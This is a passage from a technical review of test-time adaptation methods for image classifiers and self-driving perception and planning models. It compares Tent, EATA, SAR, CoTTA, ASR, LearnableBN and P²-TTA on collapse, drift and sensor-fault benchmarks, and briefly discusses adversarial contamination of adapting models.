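Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such conditions on image classifiers in *Adapt in the Wild*, using the severity-5 corruptions of ImageNet-C. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for Tent, which minimises entropy by adjusting normalisation layers. Group and layer normalisation both compute their statistics from one image at a time.

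| Test | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Tent, one image per batch | 0.1 | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| Tent, images sorted by category | 2.1 | 22.0 | 47.3 |
| Tent, sorted, no reset between corruptions | – | 0.4 | 2.3 |

With 1,000 categories, an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing. Batch normalisation does worst because a single image, or a batch from one category, gives a poor estimate of the mean and variance. The layer-normalisation results look encouraging for recent driving models except in the last row, where the network scored 32.5% on the first corruption and at most 0.4% on each of the other fourteen. One of those fourteen was a change in brightness, on which the unadapted network scored 54.7%.

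Niu and colleagues also observed that during a collapse, the gradients grow sharply and then shrink to almost nothing, while the network assigns nearly every image to one category. By then the entropy is close to zero, so minimising it produces too little gradient to move the weights back.

### Filtering inputs and protecting weights

EATA, a 2022 successor to Tent, skips unreliable inputs and resists changes to important weights. In simplified form, its loss is

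$$L = \mathbb{1}[H(x) < E_0]\,H(x) + \beta \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{0})^2$$

Here $H(x)$ is the entropy of the prediction and $E_0$ is a threshold, usually 0.4 times the largest possible entropy. The second term pulls each weight $\theta_i$ towards its original value $\theta_i^0$, more strongly when $\omega_i$ is large. $\omega_i$ is the Fisher information, which estimates how much the model's outputs depend on that weight. A planner that gives three paths probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03, above the threshold of 0.44, so EATA would not learn from that frame.

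EATA also skips inputs whose predictions resemble the recent average. On a long straight road, this filter would probably discard most frames. That limits drift but also slows adaptation to a newly dirty lens.

Neither filter can detect predictions that are confident but wrong. Pulling the weights back towards their original values still limits drift when the filters fail, but it also limits useful changes.

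### Seeking flat minima

SAR, which Niu and colleagues first published in 2023, keeps the entropy filter and changes how the model learns from the remaining inputs. It first moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla H\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla H(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla H(\theta) \rVert}\right)$$

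SAR favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the entropy, so a bad update does less damage than it would where the entropy changes sharply. If the running average of the entropy falls too low, SAR restores the original weights, since collapsed models make extremely confident predictions.

On the layer-normalisation network, Tent averaged 37.2% accuracy over three difficult settings: sorted images, mixed corruptions and single-image batches. The filter alone raised this to 52.9%, adding the search for flat minima raised it to 55.8%, and adding the restoration rule raised it to 57.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from the filter, which selects the images to learn from. SAR took about as long as Tent (115 seconds against 110 for 50,000 images) because it computed gradients for only a quarter of the images.

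SAR was less reliable over a long run. With sorted images and no scheduled reset between corruptions, it averaged 60.9% on the layer-normalisation network but only 27.4% on the group-normalisation network, below the 30.6% that network scored without adaptation.

Its 2025 successor, SAR², watches the internal features as well as the outputs. It stores a running average of the features for each predicted category, and then averages those averages. A network with no bias towards any category should be completely unsure how to classify the result. With $K$ categories and a prediction $p'$ for this overall average, SAR² penalises

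$$I = \ln K - H(p')$$

which is zero when all categories are equally likely. A second penalty discourages different features from carrying the same information. In the long run without resets, SAR² reached 49.3% on the group-normalisation network and 63.4% on the layer-normalisation one, at about twice SAR's computing time.

SAR² counts each category once in the overall average, however often it occurs, so an hour of motorway driving would not in itself look like bias. But it sorts features by predicted category, so if fog makes the model label pedestrians as posts, the pedestrians' features go into the average for posts.

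### A slow teacher and random restoration

CoTTA, also from 2022, trains a student model on pseudo-labels from a teacher model whose weights are a moving average of the student's. The teacher can average its predictions over several altered copies of an image. After each update, CoTTA resets a random selection of the student's weights to their original values.

If each weight has a 1% chance of being reset to its original value at each update, a change lasts 100 updates on average, or ten seconds at ten updates a second. This gradually removes old errors, but it also removes useful adaptation, which the model then has to relearn.

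A moving average slows drift but doesn't correct its direction. Ko, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *RobIA* that a moving-average teacher can reinforce its student's bias. They tested stereo networks, which estimate distance from the offset between the left and right camera images, on driving data. The networks went through 500 frames each of dusk, cloud and rain, ten times. The networks' training targets came from a hand-written matching algorithm that rejects pixels it can't match reliably.

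When one network, MADNet 2, updated all its weights, its average offset error in cloudy weather rose from 1.09 pixels in the first round to 2.06 in the tenth, compared with 1.22 without adaptation. The share of badly wrong pixels also rose, from 4.8% to 5.9%, but stayed below the 6.6% measured without adaptation. After ten rounds, the network therefore made fewer bad errors than it did without adaptation, but they were much larger.

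Updating every weight doesn't always cause drift. A second network, CoEx, ended with a cloudy-weather error of 0.81 pixels after updates to all its weights and 0.80 after updates mainly to its normalisation layers, compared with 0.99 without adaptation. These results also provide only weak evidence against moving-average teachers. On CoEx, full updating left 3.04% of pixels badly wrong over the whole run. Adding a moving-average teacher reduced this to 2.96%, and the teacher that Ko and colleagues propose instead reduced it to 2.93%.

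Their most useful finding is that, with a larger step size and only the algorithm's targets, the error fell on pixels that had targets but rose sharply on the rejected pixels, which had none. A method that learns only from reliable parts of the image can therefore get worse elsewhere even as its own loss keeps falling.

### Resetting when predictions become skewed

Resetting the whole model to its original weights removes all accumulated errors. The simplest method, RDumb, does this at fixed intervals, for example every 1,000 updates. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) object in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* that a fixed interval is unrelated to the actual risk of collapse, and that a full reset also discards the useful things the model has learned.

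Their method, ASR, averages the scores over a batch, turns them into probabilities $\hat{p}_k$ and measures how concentrated these are:

$$C_t = \sum_k \hat{p}_k \ln \hat{p}_k$$

$C_t$ is zero when one category has all the probability, and at its lowest when all are equally likely. ASR resets part of the model when $C_t$ rises above its running average $\bar{C}_{t-1}$, which starts deliberately high to avoid early resets. The share of layers it resets is

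$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda_r\,(C_t - \bar{C}_{t-1})$$

The reset starts with the layers nearest the output, because earlier research found that wrong labels damage those layers first. With 15 layers and $r_t = 0.5$, it covers the last eight. Another loss term pulls important weights back towards their accumulated values from before the reset.

Lim and colleagues tested this on a long stream of corrupted photographs in which one corruption fades out as another fades in. The table gives accuracy in per cent at three levels of difficulty. ROID is a 2024 method that repeatedly blends the current weights with the original ones.

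| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| EATA without weight protection | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Protecting important weights doubled EATA's accuracy at the medium level, but at the hard level EATA still did worse than no adaptation. CoTTA did worse than no adaptation at the easy and medium levels, even though it uses a teacher and restores weights. ASR helped most where collapse was most likely. In an ablation, its average accuracy over the three levels fell from 38.3% to 35.9% when resets happened at fixed intervals, and to 35.4% when every reset covered the whole model.

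The timing of resets also mattered more when corruptions lasted for varying lengths of time, as weather and dirt do. On a hard stream of this kind, resets at fixed intervals lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

Skewed predictions can be correct in driving, so ASR might reset just because a car has left a city for a motorway. Lim and colleagues found that false alarms did little harm. Lowering the threshold caused more of them but improved accuracy. They argue that a skewed batch produces biased updates whether or not the model has begun to collapse. If a car has mud on its lens, though, a false alarm could discard a correction the car still needs. Small batches are another difficulty. Accuracy fell as batches shrank, and the smallest tested had 16 images. With a single image and a single prediction, $C_t$ measures only how confident that prediction is.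 A detector would have many predictions per frame to average, but they would all come from the same scene.

### Batch normalisation in driving detectors

*Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies the small-batch problem on BEVFormer, a large camera-based detector. The researchers gave it one sample at a time from nuScenes-C, a corrupted version of nuScenes. The table shows the nuScenes detection score on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over three corruption severities.

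| Method | Low light | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 32.1 | 48.0 | 33.3 |
| AdaBN (statistics from the test data) | 7.7 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| ReviseBN (stored and new statistics mixed) | 26.3 | 41.8 | 35.6 |
| Tent | 20.7 | 33.2 | 21.6 |
| LearnableBN | 36.7 | 48.2 | 39.4 |

(The paper prints Tent's average for motion blur as 28.2, but its scores for the three severities average 21.6.)

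Liao and colleagues give two main reasons why the older methods fail here. One sample is too little to estimate the statistics of foggy or dark images, and an error in one layer's statistics changes the inputs to the following layers, so errors accumulate in a deep network. Entropy minimisation also has a problem specific to detection. A detector proposes many candidate boxes for each object, and minimising entropy can raise the confidence of poor ones without improving their positions.

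Their fix, LearnableBN, gives each layer $m$ its own mixing coefficient $\varphi_m$:

$$\mu = (1-\varphi_m)\,\mu_{\text{past}} + \varphi_m\,\mu_{\text{now}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = (1-\varphi_m)\,\sigma^2_{\text{past}} + \varphi_m\,\sigma^2_{\text{now}}$$

The coefficients start at 0.00001, so at first the layers rely almost entirely on past statistics. Adaptation changes only these coefficients, not the model's weights. The loss combines entropy with a term that pulls two boxes together when they overlap by more than a threshold, on the assumption that they cover the same object.

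To limit bad updates, LearnableBN adapts in two stages, first with a tiny step size and then with one ten times larger. It compares the predictions from the two stages and treats a sample as stable only if the difference is among the lowest 10% so far.

The gains were largest under heavy corruption. In the worst motion blur, the score rose from 23.3 to 33.3, which is probably the "about 10%" improvement in the abstract. In snow, the average score rose from 23.0 to 27.2. Where the detector already performed well, the safeguards mostly prevented harm. Under brightness changes, for instance, the unadapted model scored 49.1. LearnableBN with the entropy loss alone reduced this to 45.8. The box term raised it to 46.8, and the two-stage filter raised it to 48.4, still slightly below the unadapted score.

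The older methods don't fail on every detector. On Sparse4D, another camera-based model, Tent raised the motion-blur score from 35.6 to 39.1, close to LearnableBN's 40.4. The box term also rewards agreement rather than accuracy, so it can't correct a fault that shifts all the boxes for a car in the same direction. LearnableBN resets its coefficients to their starting values for each new kind of data. A benchmark marks those changes, but a self-driving car would have to detect them itself, such as when fog lifts.

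### A moving box and a check on each update

P²-TTA, which trains a driving model on perception entropy and the car's observed motion, has a stabiliser with three parts. Fang and colleagues keep a teacher $\theta^*$, a moving average of the accepted weights. After the optimiser proposes new weights $\theta'$, the method clips each one to a small interval around the teacher's value:

$$\hat{\theta} = \min\big(\max(\theta',\; \theta^* - r),\; \theta^* + r\big), \qquad r = 0.005$$

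It then reruns the previous frame's plan with the clipped weights. If the planned position now fits the car's observed position better than it did with the old weights, the method keeps the update. Otherwise it restores the old weights and the optimiser's internal state. Finally, it updates the teacher:

$$\theta^*_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,\theta^* + 0.2\,\theta$$

Suppose a scale and its teacher value both start at 1.000 and the optimiser proposes 1.010. Clipping reduces this to 1.005. If the check accepts it, the teacher moves to 1.001, and the next update can raise the scale to at most 1.006.

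The box therefore limits each step but not the total change, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. If every update pushes in the same direction and passes the check, the teacher's scale changes by 0.001 each time. Over the roughly 40 frames of a nuScenes scene, the scale can change by at most about 0.044 before the test restores the original weights. After 1,000 accepted updates, it could change by about 1, enough to reduce a scale of 1 to zero. At ten updates a second, that would take under two minutes, though the check might stop such a run.

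Fang and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on UniAD under severity-5 Gaussian noise. The table gives recovery rates.

| Version | L2 error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full stabiliser | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Without the moving-average teacher | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Without clipping | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| Without the check and rollback | 21.5% | −1.5% |
| No stabiliser | 13.6% | 21.2% |

All three parts seem to help, and the check matters most for collisions. However, removing only the check or only the clipping gave worse collision results than removing the whole stabiliser, and Fang and colleagues don't explain why. The counts are small (the full method and the version without the check differ by roughly 14 plans out of 6,000), so the order of the weaker versions may be partly due to chance.

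They also tracked the error through the scenes. In frames 21 to 25, SparseDrive recovered 25.8% of its lost L2 accuracy with the stabiliser. Without the stabiliser, adaptation made the error worse, for a recovery rate of −27.5%. The error was 1.33 m with no adaptation, 1.28 m with stabilised adaptation and 1.39 m with unstabilised adaptation. The setback was temporary, and by frames 31 to 35 the unstabilised version had a recovery rate of 32.5%, against 45.7% for the full method. On DistillDrive, the unstabilised version was ahead in frames 6 to 10 (31.5% against 24.2%) and slightly behind by the end.

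In another test, contrast corruption worsened over ten frames and eased over the next ten, and the weights carried over from frame to frame. Adaptation reduced L2 error by 9.6% and collisions by 15.5%, averaged over five models. This test lasted only a few seconds, and none of the tests ran long enough to show whether the stabiliser prevents the slow drift that the box permits.

### The older safeguards on a driving model

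The UniAD runs of Tent, EATA and SAR with P²-TTA's combined loss can also be used to compare update rules directly. Fang and colleagues added CoTTA to the comparison and gave every method the same adjustable parameters and resets between scenes.

| Method | L2 error (m) | L2 recovery | Collisions (%) | Collision recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 1.38 | – | 0.95 | – |
| Tent | 1.31 | 15.6% | 0.88 | 10.5% |
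| EATA | 1.32 | 13.5% | 0.74 | 31.8% |
| EATA without weight protection | 1.35 | 6.6% | 0.73 | 32.8% |
| SAR | 1.31 | 15.8% | 0.88 | 10.5% |
| CoTTA | 1.37 | 2.5% | 0.82 | 19.8% |
| P²-TTA | 1.25 | 29.5% | 0.72 | 34.8% |

P²-TTA has a clear lead in L2 error, but its lead over EATA in collisions is only one or two hundredths of a percentage point, or about one plan. P²-TTA without its stabiliser should be almost the same method as Tent with the combined loss, yet it removed 21.2% of the added collisions and Tent removed only 10.5%. If two nearly identical methods can differ by that much, the collision results aren't enough to rank EATA and P²-TTA.

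SAR's results are almost identical to Tent's, which suggests that SAR's filter and search for flat minima made little difference in 20-second scenes. Tent collapsed on photographs over thousands of updates without a reset, and this comparison doesn't include those conditions. It therefore shows which method adapts best over a short scene, but not which would be safest over an hour.

### When a model writes its own training data

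A model may drift because it learns from poor data, or because its updates also make the next data worse. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, October 2026) separates these explanations in an experiment on language models, not driving models. The models wrote text in chunks and took a training step on each chunk. At intervals, the researchers measured how well the models predicted human-written passages.

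Over 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), keeping these updates raised the prediction loss by 3.01 nats on a small model, 6.00 on a medium one and 0.40 on the largest, compared with discarding them. Luo and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the original model generate the text while a separate copy trained on it. The second copy was still updated after every chunk, but its updates could no longer affect the text it trained on next. This removed over 98% of the increase in loss on the small and medium models.

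The size of the weight change did not predict harm well. In the small model, weights moved further from their starting values when the model trained on text generated by the frozen copy (relative change 0.0139) than in the full feedback loop (0.0086), though the loop damaged the model far more. Training on human text moved the weights furthest and improved the model. If the same holds for driving models, keeping weights close to a reference, as EATA and P²-TTA do, limits harm only indirectly.

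Resetting the weights every eight chunks removed 94% of the damage but kept only 44% of the benefit from learning on human text. A more selective method, Settlement, tests each update on a separate human-written passage and keeps it only if the model's predictions on that passage get no worse. On the small model's own text, Settlement accepted 22 of 936 updates, and the final loss was within 0.07 nats of the model that discarded them all. On a stream of human text, it accepted 89 of 113.

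P²-TTA's check resembles Settlement, but it tests each update on the same observed position that the update was just trained on. Passing the check therefore shows that the update fits that observation, but not that it helps elsewhere. Luo and colleagues found that updates typically improved prediction of the chunk they were trained on but made the next human passage harder to predict. A car could run a stricter test on data the update hasn't used, such as an object that only the lidar detected.

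In recorded data, a driving model's weights don't affect the camera images or how mud obscures them, so the car's situation is closer to the frozen-writer experiment, in which little went wrong. But with pseudo-labels the model still generates its own training targets, and once it controls the car, its decisions also affect what the cameras record next. Open-loop tests leave out this effect of driving decisions, so they may make adaptation look more stable than it would be on the road.

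### Deliberate contamination

An attacker could also cause harmful updates deliberately. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) showed that adding a small share of malicious images to a test batch can make adapting image classifiers misclassify other, unaltered images in the batch. If a model's weights and statistics are fixed, one input can't affect the prediction for another in this way.

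A car that processes one frame at a time has no other images in its batch, but each update to its weights affects how it processes later frames. A misleading pattern beside the road could, in principle, still influence the model after the car has passed it. Entropy filters offer limited protection, because an attacker can design inputs that the model classifies confidently. An attack that affects only one kind of object might not skew the predictions enough to trigger a reset.

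A check against an independent measurement is harder to defeat because the attacker must corrupt that measurement too, but it still depends on the measurement being accurate. When Fang and colleagues added random errors to UniAD's position and heading data, along with motion blur, P²-TTA recovered between 57% and 72% of the lost L2 accuracy at the three milder levels. With typical errors of 2 metres and 5 degrees, it recovered 3.9%, and with 4 metres and 10 degrees, it recovered nothing. An attacker who could shift the satellite position steadily in one direction might do more harm than these random errors, because the false positions would be consistent with one another and the check could keep accepting updates that fit them.

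## Do the measured gains carry over to driving with a failed sensor?

Researchers measured most of the reported gains from test-time adaptation in driving on recordings with simulated noise, blur or weather. The gains carry over to a car with a failed sensor only if the simulated damage resembles real damage closely enough and the updates help soon enough while the model is driving.

### Simulated and real faults

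The tests of P²-TTA (Fang and colleagues) and RoboDriveVLM (Liao and colleagues) together cover noise, weather, changes in lighting, motion blur, and position and heading errors. None includes a camera that is switched off, a lens partly covered with mud or a sensor knocked out of alignment.

The available data partly explain this choice. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) find that public datasets for difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather. They sort camera, lidar and radar faults by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or several of these at once. Their toolkit simulates 94 faults and can insert them in bursts, or runs of consecutive faulty frames. A burst in the middle of a clean drive would show how an adapting model responds when a fault begins and ends, which tests with constant corruption can't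 show.

The effects of carefully simulated faults seem to carry over to real cars fairly often. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues simulated faults such as cracked lenses and shifted lidars in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. They ran each scenario with and without the fault to find the safety violations it caused. More than 60% of these violations also occurred in experiments with a real car. But they modelled these faults on particular sensor parts, and random speckle over a whole image is a much cruder simulation of a broken camera.

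### The cost of each failure before adaptation

Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, measured how much 16 kinds of damage hurt six camera-lidar detectors that did not adapt. For each kind, they averaged the nuScenes detection score over three severities and divided it by the clean score:

$$RS = \frac{A_1 + A_2 + A_3}{3\,A_{\text{clean}}} \times 100\%$$

The table shows this percentage for 12 of the 16 kinds, with the mean across the six detectors and the values for the detectors that are weakest and strongest overall.

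| Damage | At the highest severity | Mean of six | BEVFusion | CMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | strong jitter | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Frozen frames | 60% chance per frame | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Fog | 50 m visibility | 76% | 75% | 80% |
| Snow | 70 mm per hour | 75% | 75% | 83% |
| Camera-lidar misalignment | 3°, in 60% of the data | 73% | 72% | 81% |
| Dead cameras | 5 of 6 | 68% | 64% | 72% |
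| Lost camera frames | 5 in 6 | 67% | 64% | 70% |
| Crosstalk from other lidars | 12% interference | 61% | 44% | 70% |
| Incomplete lidar echoes | 95% drop ratio | 58% | 45% | 74% |
| Lost lidar beams | 20 of 32 | 45% | 30% | 65% |
| Dead cameras and lost beams | both of the above | 38% | 30% | 48% |
| Lost frames and lost beams | both of the above | 38% | 30% | 46% |

Adaptation studies usually simulate the kinds of damage near the top of the table, but the most harmful kinds are hardware faults. The ranking depends on the chosen severities, since there is no standard way to equate 50 metres of visibility with 20 lost beams. Thai and colleagues treat scores from different corruption benchmarks only as context, because the benchmarks use different corruption methods, severity levels and scoring software.

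BEVFusion kept 30.25% of its score when only lidar beams were lost, and exactly the same share when cameras or camera frames were missing as well. This seems odd, because its score fell by more than a third when only cameras were lost. Perhaps BEVFusion doesn't use the images once the lidar is poor, or perhaps the combined test didn't apply the camera damage to this model.

Hao and colleagues also tested four networks that map lanes and road edges, and the faults ranked differently. In snow, these networks kept 20% to 24% of their scores on clean data, compared with 82% to 97% when lidar echoes were incomplete. A planner needs to know where both obstacles and lanes are, so neither ranking alone shows how much a fault would affect driving.

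Losing the lidar completely can lower a detector's score by anywhere from about 20% to 100%, depending on the detector's design and training. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026), the standard fusion detectors fell to an mAP of zero without lidar. *MambaFusion*, whose training included missing sensors, kept 79.7% of its detection score without lidar and 87.9% without any cameras.

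### A single update on NAVSIM

On NAVSIM, Fang and colleagues gave seven planners severity-5 Gaussian noise and allowed one update per sample. The table shows PDMS.

| Planner | Clean | Noisy | Adapted | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 88.0 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 8.1% |
| WoTE | 89.9 | 79.7 | 80.2 | 4.9% |
| DriveLaW | 89.0 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 7.1% |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 30.0% |
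| GoalFlow | 91.4 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 9.0% |
| LTF | 88.8 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 1.6% |
| MeanFuser | 89.0 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 4.4% |

All seven planners improved, with a mean recovery rate of 9.3%. The mean falls to 5.9% without DriveVLA-W0, which lost only one point to the noise and regained 0.3. On average, the planners lost 8.8 points to noise and regained 0.5 through adaptation. LTF and MeanFuser lost the most points and recovered among the smallest shares of their losses.

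These recoveries are much smaller than the 36.4% mean recovery in L2 error on nuScenes. The measures differ, but the number of updates probably matters too, because on nuScenes the weights keep changing for a whole scene. The NAVSIM figure may be more relevant just after a sensor fails.

### Ten routes in closed loop

Fang and colleagues also ran five models on ten routes of Bench2Drive, again with severity-5 Gaussian noise on the images. Each cell gives the clean, noisy and adapted results in that order.

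| Model | Driving score | Successful routes (of 10) | Routes with a collision (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 / 38.7 / 43.7 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 5 / 7 / 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 / 52.1 / 56.0 | 2 / 2 / 3 | 6 / 7 / 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 / 40.6 / 45.3 | 6 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 8 / 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 / 50.0 / 59.3 | 4 / 2 / 2 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 / 68.6 / 74.2 | 7 / 4 / 6 | 2 / 4 / 3 |

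With adaptation, the driving score rose for every model, by 5.7 points on average, which is 27% of the drop caused by noise. Over all 50 runs, the number with a collision rose from 18 to 33 with noise and fell to 28 with adaptation. TransFuser++ accounts for three of the five fewer runs with a collision. It still completed only two routes successfully, so something else must have gone wrong on the others. SparseDriveV2 gained 4.7 points but still collided on eight routes out of ten, against two with clean images.

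The gains are probably smaller than they look, because Fang and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest adapted driving score wherever several were available. Suppose a method with no effect is tried in five configurations, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the five would on average beat the true score by about 4.7 points. The paper doesn't give the number of configurations or the variation between runs, so readers can't correct the results for this selection effect.

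With ten routes, the results probably vary substantially by chance. TCP-traj scored higher with noise and adaptation than on clean images, a recovery rate of 160%. Fang and colleagues say they averaged all their results over three runs, but every success and collision rate here is a multiple of 10%, as expected from a single run.

It is still the best evidence that P²-TTA can help a model that controls the car. When a car follows its own plan, comparing its position with that plan provides little information, so the gains may come mainly from the entropy term, but no closed-loop ablation tested this. The cameras also sent images throughout.

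### When the position data are wrong

P²-TTA uses the car's measured position as a training target and to decide which updates to keep, so a positioning fault affects the correction as well as the plan. Fang and colleagues tested this on UniAD by adding random position and heading errors, together with motion blur. The table gives L2 errors and collision rates. On clean inputs, these were 0.94 metres and 0.29%.

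| Typical position and heading error | L2, unadapted (m) | L2, adapted (m) | L2 recovery | Collisions, unadapted (%) | Collisions, adapted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m, 0.5° | 1.62 | 1.14 | 70.4% | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 m, 1° | 1.85 | 1.19 | 72.1% | 1.22 | 0.29 |
| 1 m, 2° | 1.68 | 1.25 | 57.5% | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| 2 m, 5° | 2.30 | 2.25 | 3.9% | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 4 m, 10° | 4.05 | 4.06 | −0.3% | 2.68 | 1.43 |

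L2 recovery dropped sharply between the third and fourth levels. At the highest level, adaptation still removed about half of the collisions that the errors had added. The entropy term doesn't use the position data, which might explain part of this.

At the milder levels, UniAD recovered far more than it did under image noise (29.5%). UniAD takes the car's motion readings as input, and the layers P²-TTA adjusts include the one that processes them. The updates may simply have made the model less sensitive to a bad input.

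The 57.5% figure is less certain than the others because it may rest on a misprint. At that level, the adapted L2 error grows by only 0.25 metres between 2 and 3 seconds ahead, compared with at least 0.8 metres at every other level. UniAD is also unusual, since with the same 1-metre and 2-degree errors, L2 recovery was 18.6% on ST-P3, 8.9% on SparseDrive and between 2% and 3% on DistillDrive and DiffusionDrive.

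A short calculation suggests why larger errors ruin the training target. P²-TTA compares movements between frames, so it uses the difference between two measured positions. If each position has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$ along one axis, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in successive frames, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

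The simulation appears to draw errors independently for each frame, so $\rho$ is 0. When $\sigma$ is 2 metres, the measured movement between two frames is typically off by 2.8 metres, while a car at 36 km/h moves only 5 metres between frames half a second apart.

Real satellite positioning errors often change slowly. If successive errors had a correlation of 0.99, the same 2-metre error would distort the measured movement by only about 0.3 metres. The test may therefore overstate the harm from a slowly drifting position, although it is more realistic for sudden jumps, such as those that reflections from tall buildings can cause. By contrast, a heading sensor that stays 5 degrees off would turn every target the same way.

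Engineers can also program a car to stop driving normally when it loses position data. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an autonomous racing car that makes an emergency stop if it loses its inertial sensor, its wheel-speed signal, or both of its sources of absolute position (satellite and lidar). The rule responds to signals that drop out or arrive late. Detecting data that arrive on time but are 4 metres wrong would require another check, which an adapting car would need even more because it also learns from the data.

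### The first few seconds

Fang and colleagues measured average update times of 8 to 47 milliseconds across six models, with a mean of 19.9. A car at 50 km/h travels about 65 centimetres in 47 milliseconds, so the computation itself causes little delay.

The corrections take much longer to have an effect. Fang and colleagues report L2 recovery over time for three models, and on all three it was exactly zero in the first five frames of a scene. They don't explain this, but an exact zero suggests that the updates had not yet affected the plans. On UniAD, recovery then reached 17% in frames 6 to 10 and 27% in frames 26 to 30.

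The paper doesn't state the frame rate for this test. A nuScenes scene has about 40 labelled frames in 20 seconds, so if the test used those frames, the first five cover 2.5 seconds. US road designers conventionally allow a driver that long to notice a hazard and start braking. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about 35 metres before adaptation helped at all, and about 175 metres before UniAD reached 27%. More frequent updates might shorten these distances, but neighbouring frames would then be more alike, and the model might learn less from each.

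The first five frames were also the worst. UniAD's noisy L2 error was 2.66 metres in those frames and 1.29 metres in the next five. Part of this difference is probably an effect of the test, because a model at the start of a scene has no memory of earlier frames. A car whose camera fails mid-drive would still have that memory, at least briefly.

The timings come from Nvidia A800 data-centre GPUs. The research car in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) carries an RTX 5080, a desktop GPU, among other processors. Any extra step in its camera processing has to finish within 33 milliseconds. UniAD's average update would take longer than that even on the A800. DiffusionDrive's average is 16 milliseconds, but the standard deviation is 18 milliseconds, so some updates would probably exceed the limit. The driving model also needs processor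 time, and a training step takes more memory than running the network because it has to keep intermediate results for the gradient.

A car could save computation by adapting only when something is wrong, but it would first have to detect the problem. Fang and colleagues leave open when to trigger, pause and resume adaptation, and how to adjust the step size as conditions change. Starting late would add to the seconds already lost. Failing to pause could be worse if the failure were in the position data.

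### Mud and raindrops on a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco directly compared offline tests with real driving, but without test-time adaptation. They added simulated damage to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars. They tested two driving systems, a small neural network that turns camera images into steering commands and a conventional lidar-based system.

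Offline errors predicted driving failures poorly. For the camera network, the rank correlation between offline steering error and failure rate was 0.56, and none of the five worst cases offline were among the five worst on the street. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40. Gaussian noise and a high-pass filter both caused an average steering error of 0.10 offline, but at the highest severity the car finished the route with the noise and hit something with the filter.

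Even the live tests simplified the weather. Two published snow simulators for lidar averaged 22 and 36 seconds per scan, far over the 200-millisecond limit, so Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote a faster approximation.

They then drove the camera network in real adverse conditions, three times in each. It failed every run with mud on the windscreen, raindrops or sun glare, and completed one of three on wet ground. The same network had finished its route with simulated raindrops at the highest severity. The comparison is imperfect because the real-weather route was somewhat longer, but the runs with real raindrops ended after 35% to 61% of it. If a car can finish with severe Gaussian noise or simulated raindrops but not with real raindrops, recovery rates under simulated noise may not hold for a wet or dirty lens.

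Simulated damage was more useful as training material. Before driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a second version of the network on images with the same kinds of simulated damage, using true labels. This version completed all 12 runs in the four adverse conditions. Both versions were trained on the street where they were tested, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar roads. Still, a network with fixed weights handled real mud, and no planner that adapts while driving has a comparable result.

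Nobody appears to have published a closed-loop or on-road test that updates a driving planner's weights after a sensor fails completely. The closest experiments are in robotics. Simulated walking robots partly recovered after one joint reading went to zero, and a robot arm made more progress with adaptation when researchers disturbed its view, sometimes by covering a camera. A car that loses its only forward camera has fewer substitutes for the missing data, though adaptation might help the planner make better use of the remaining sensors.
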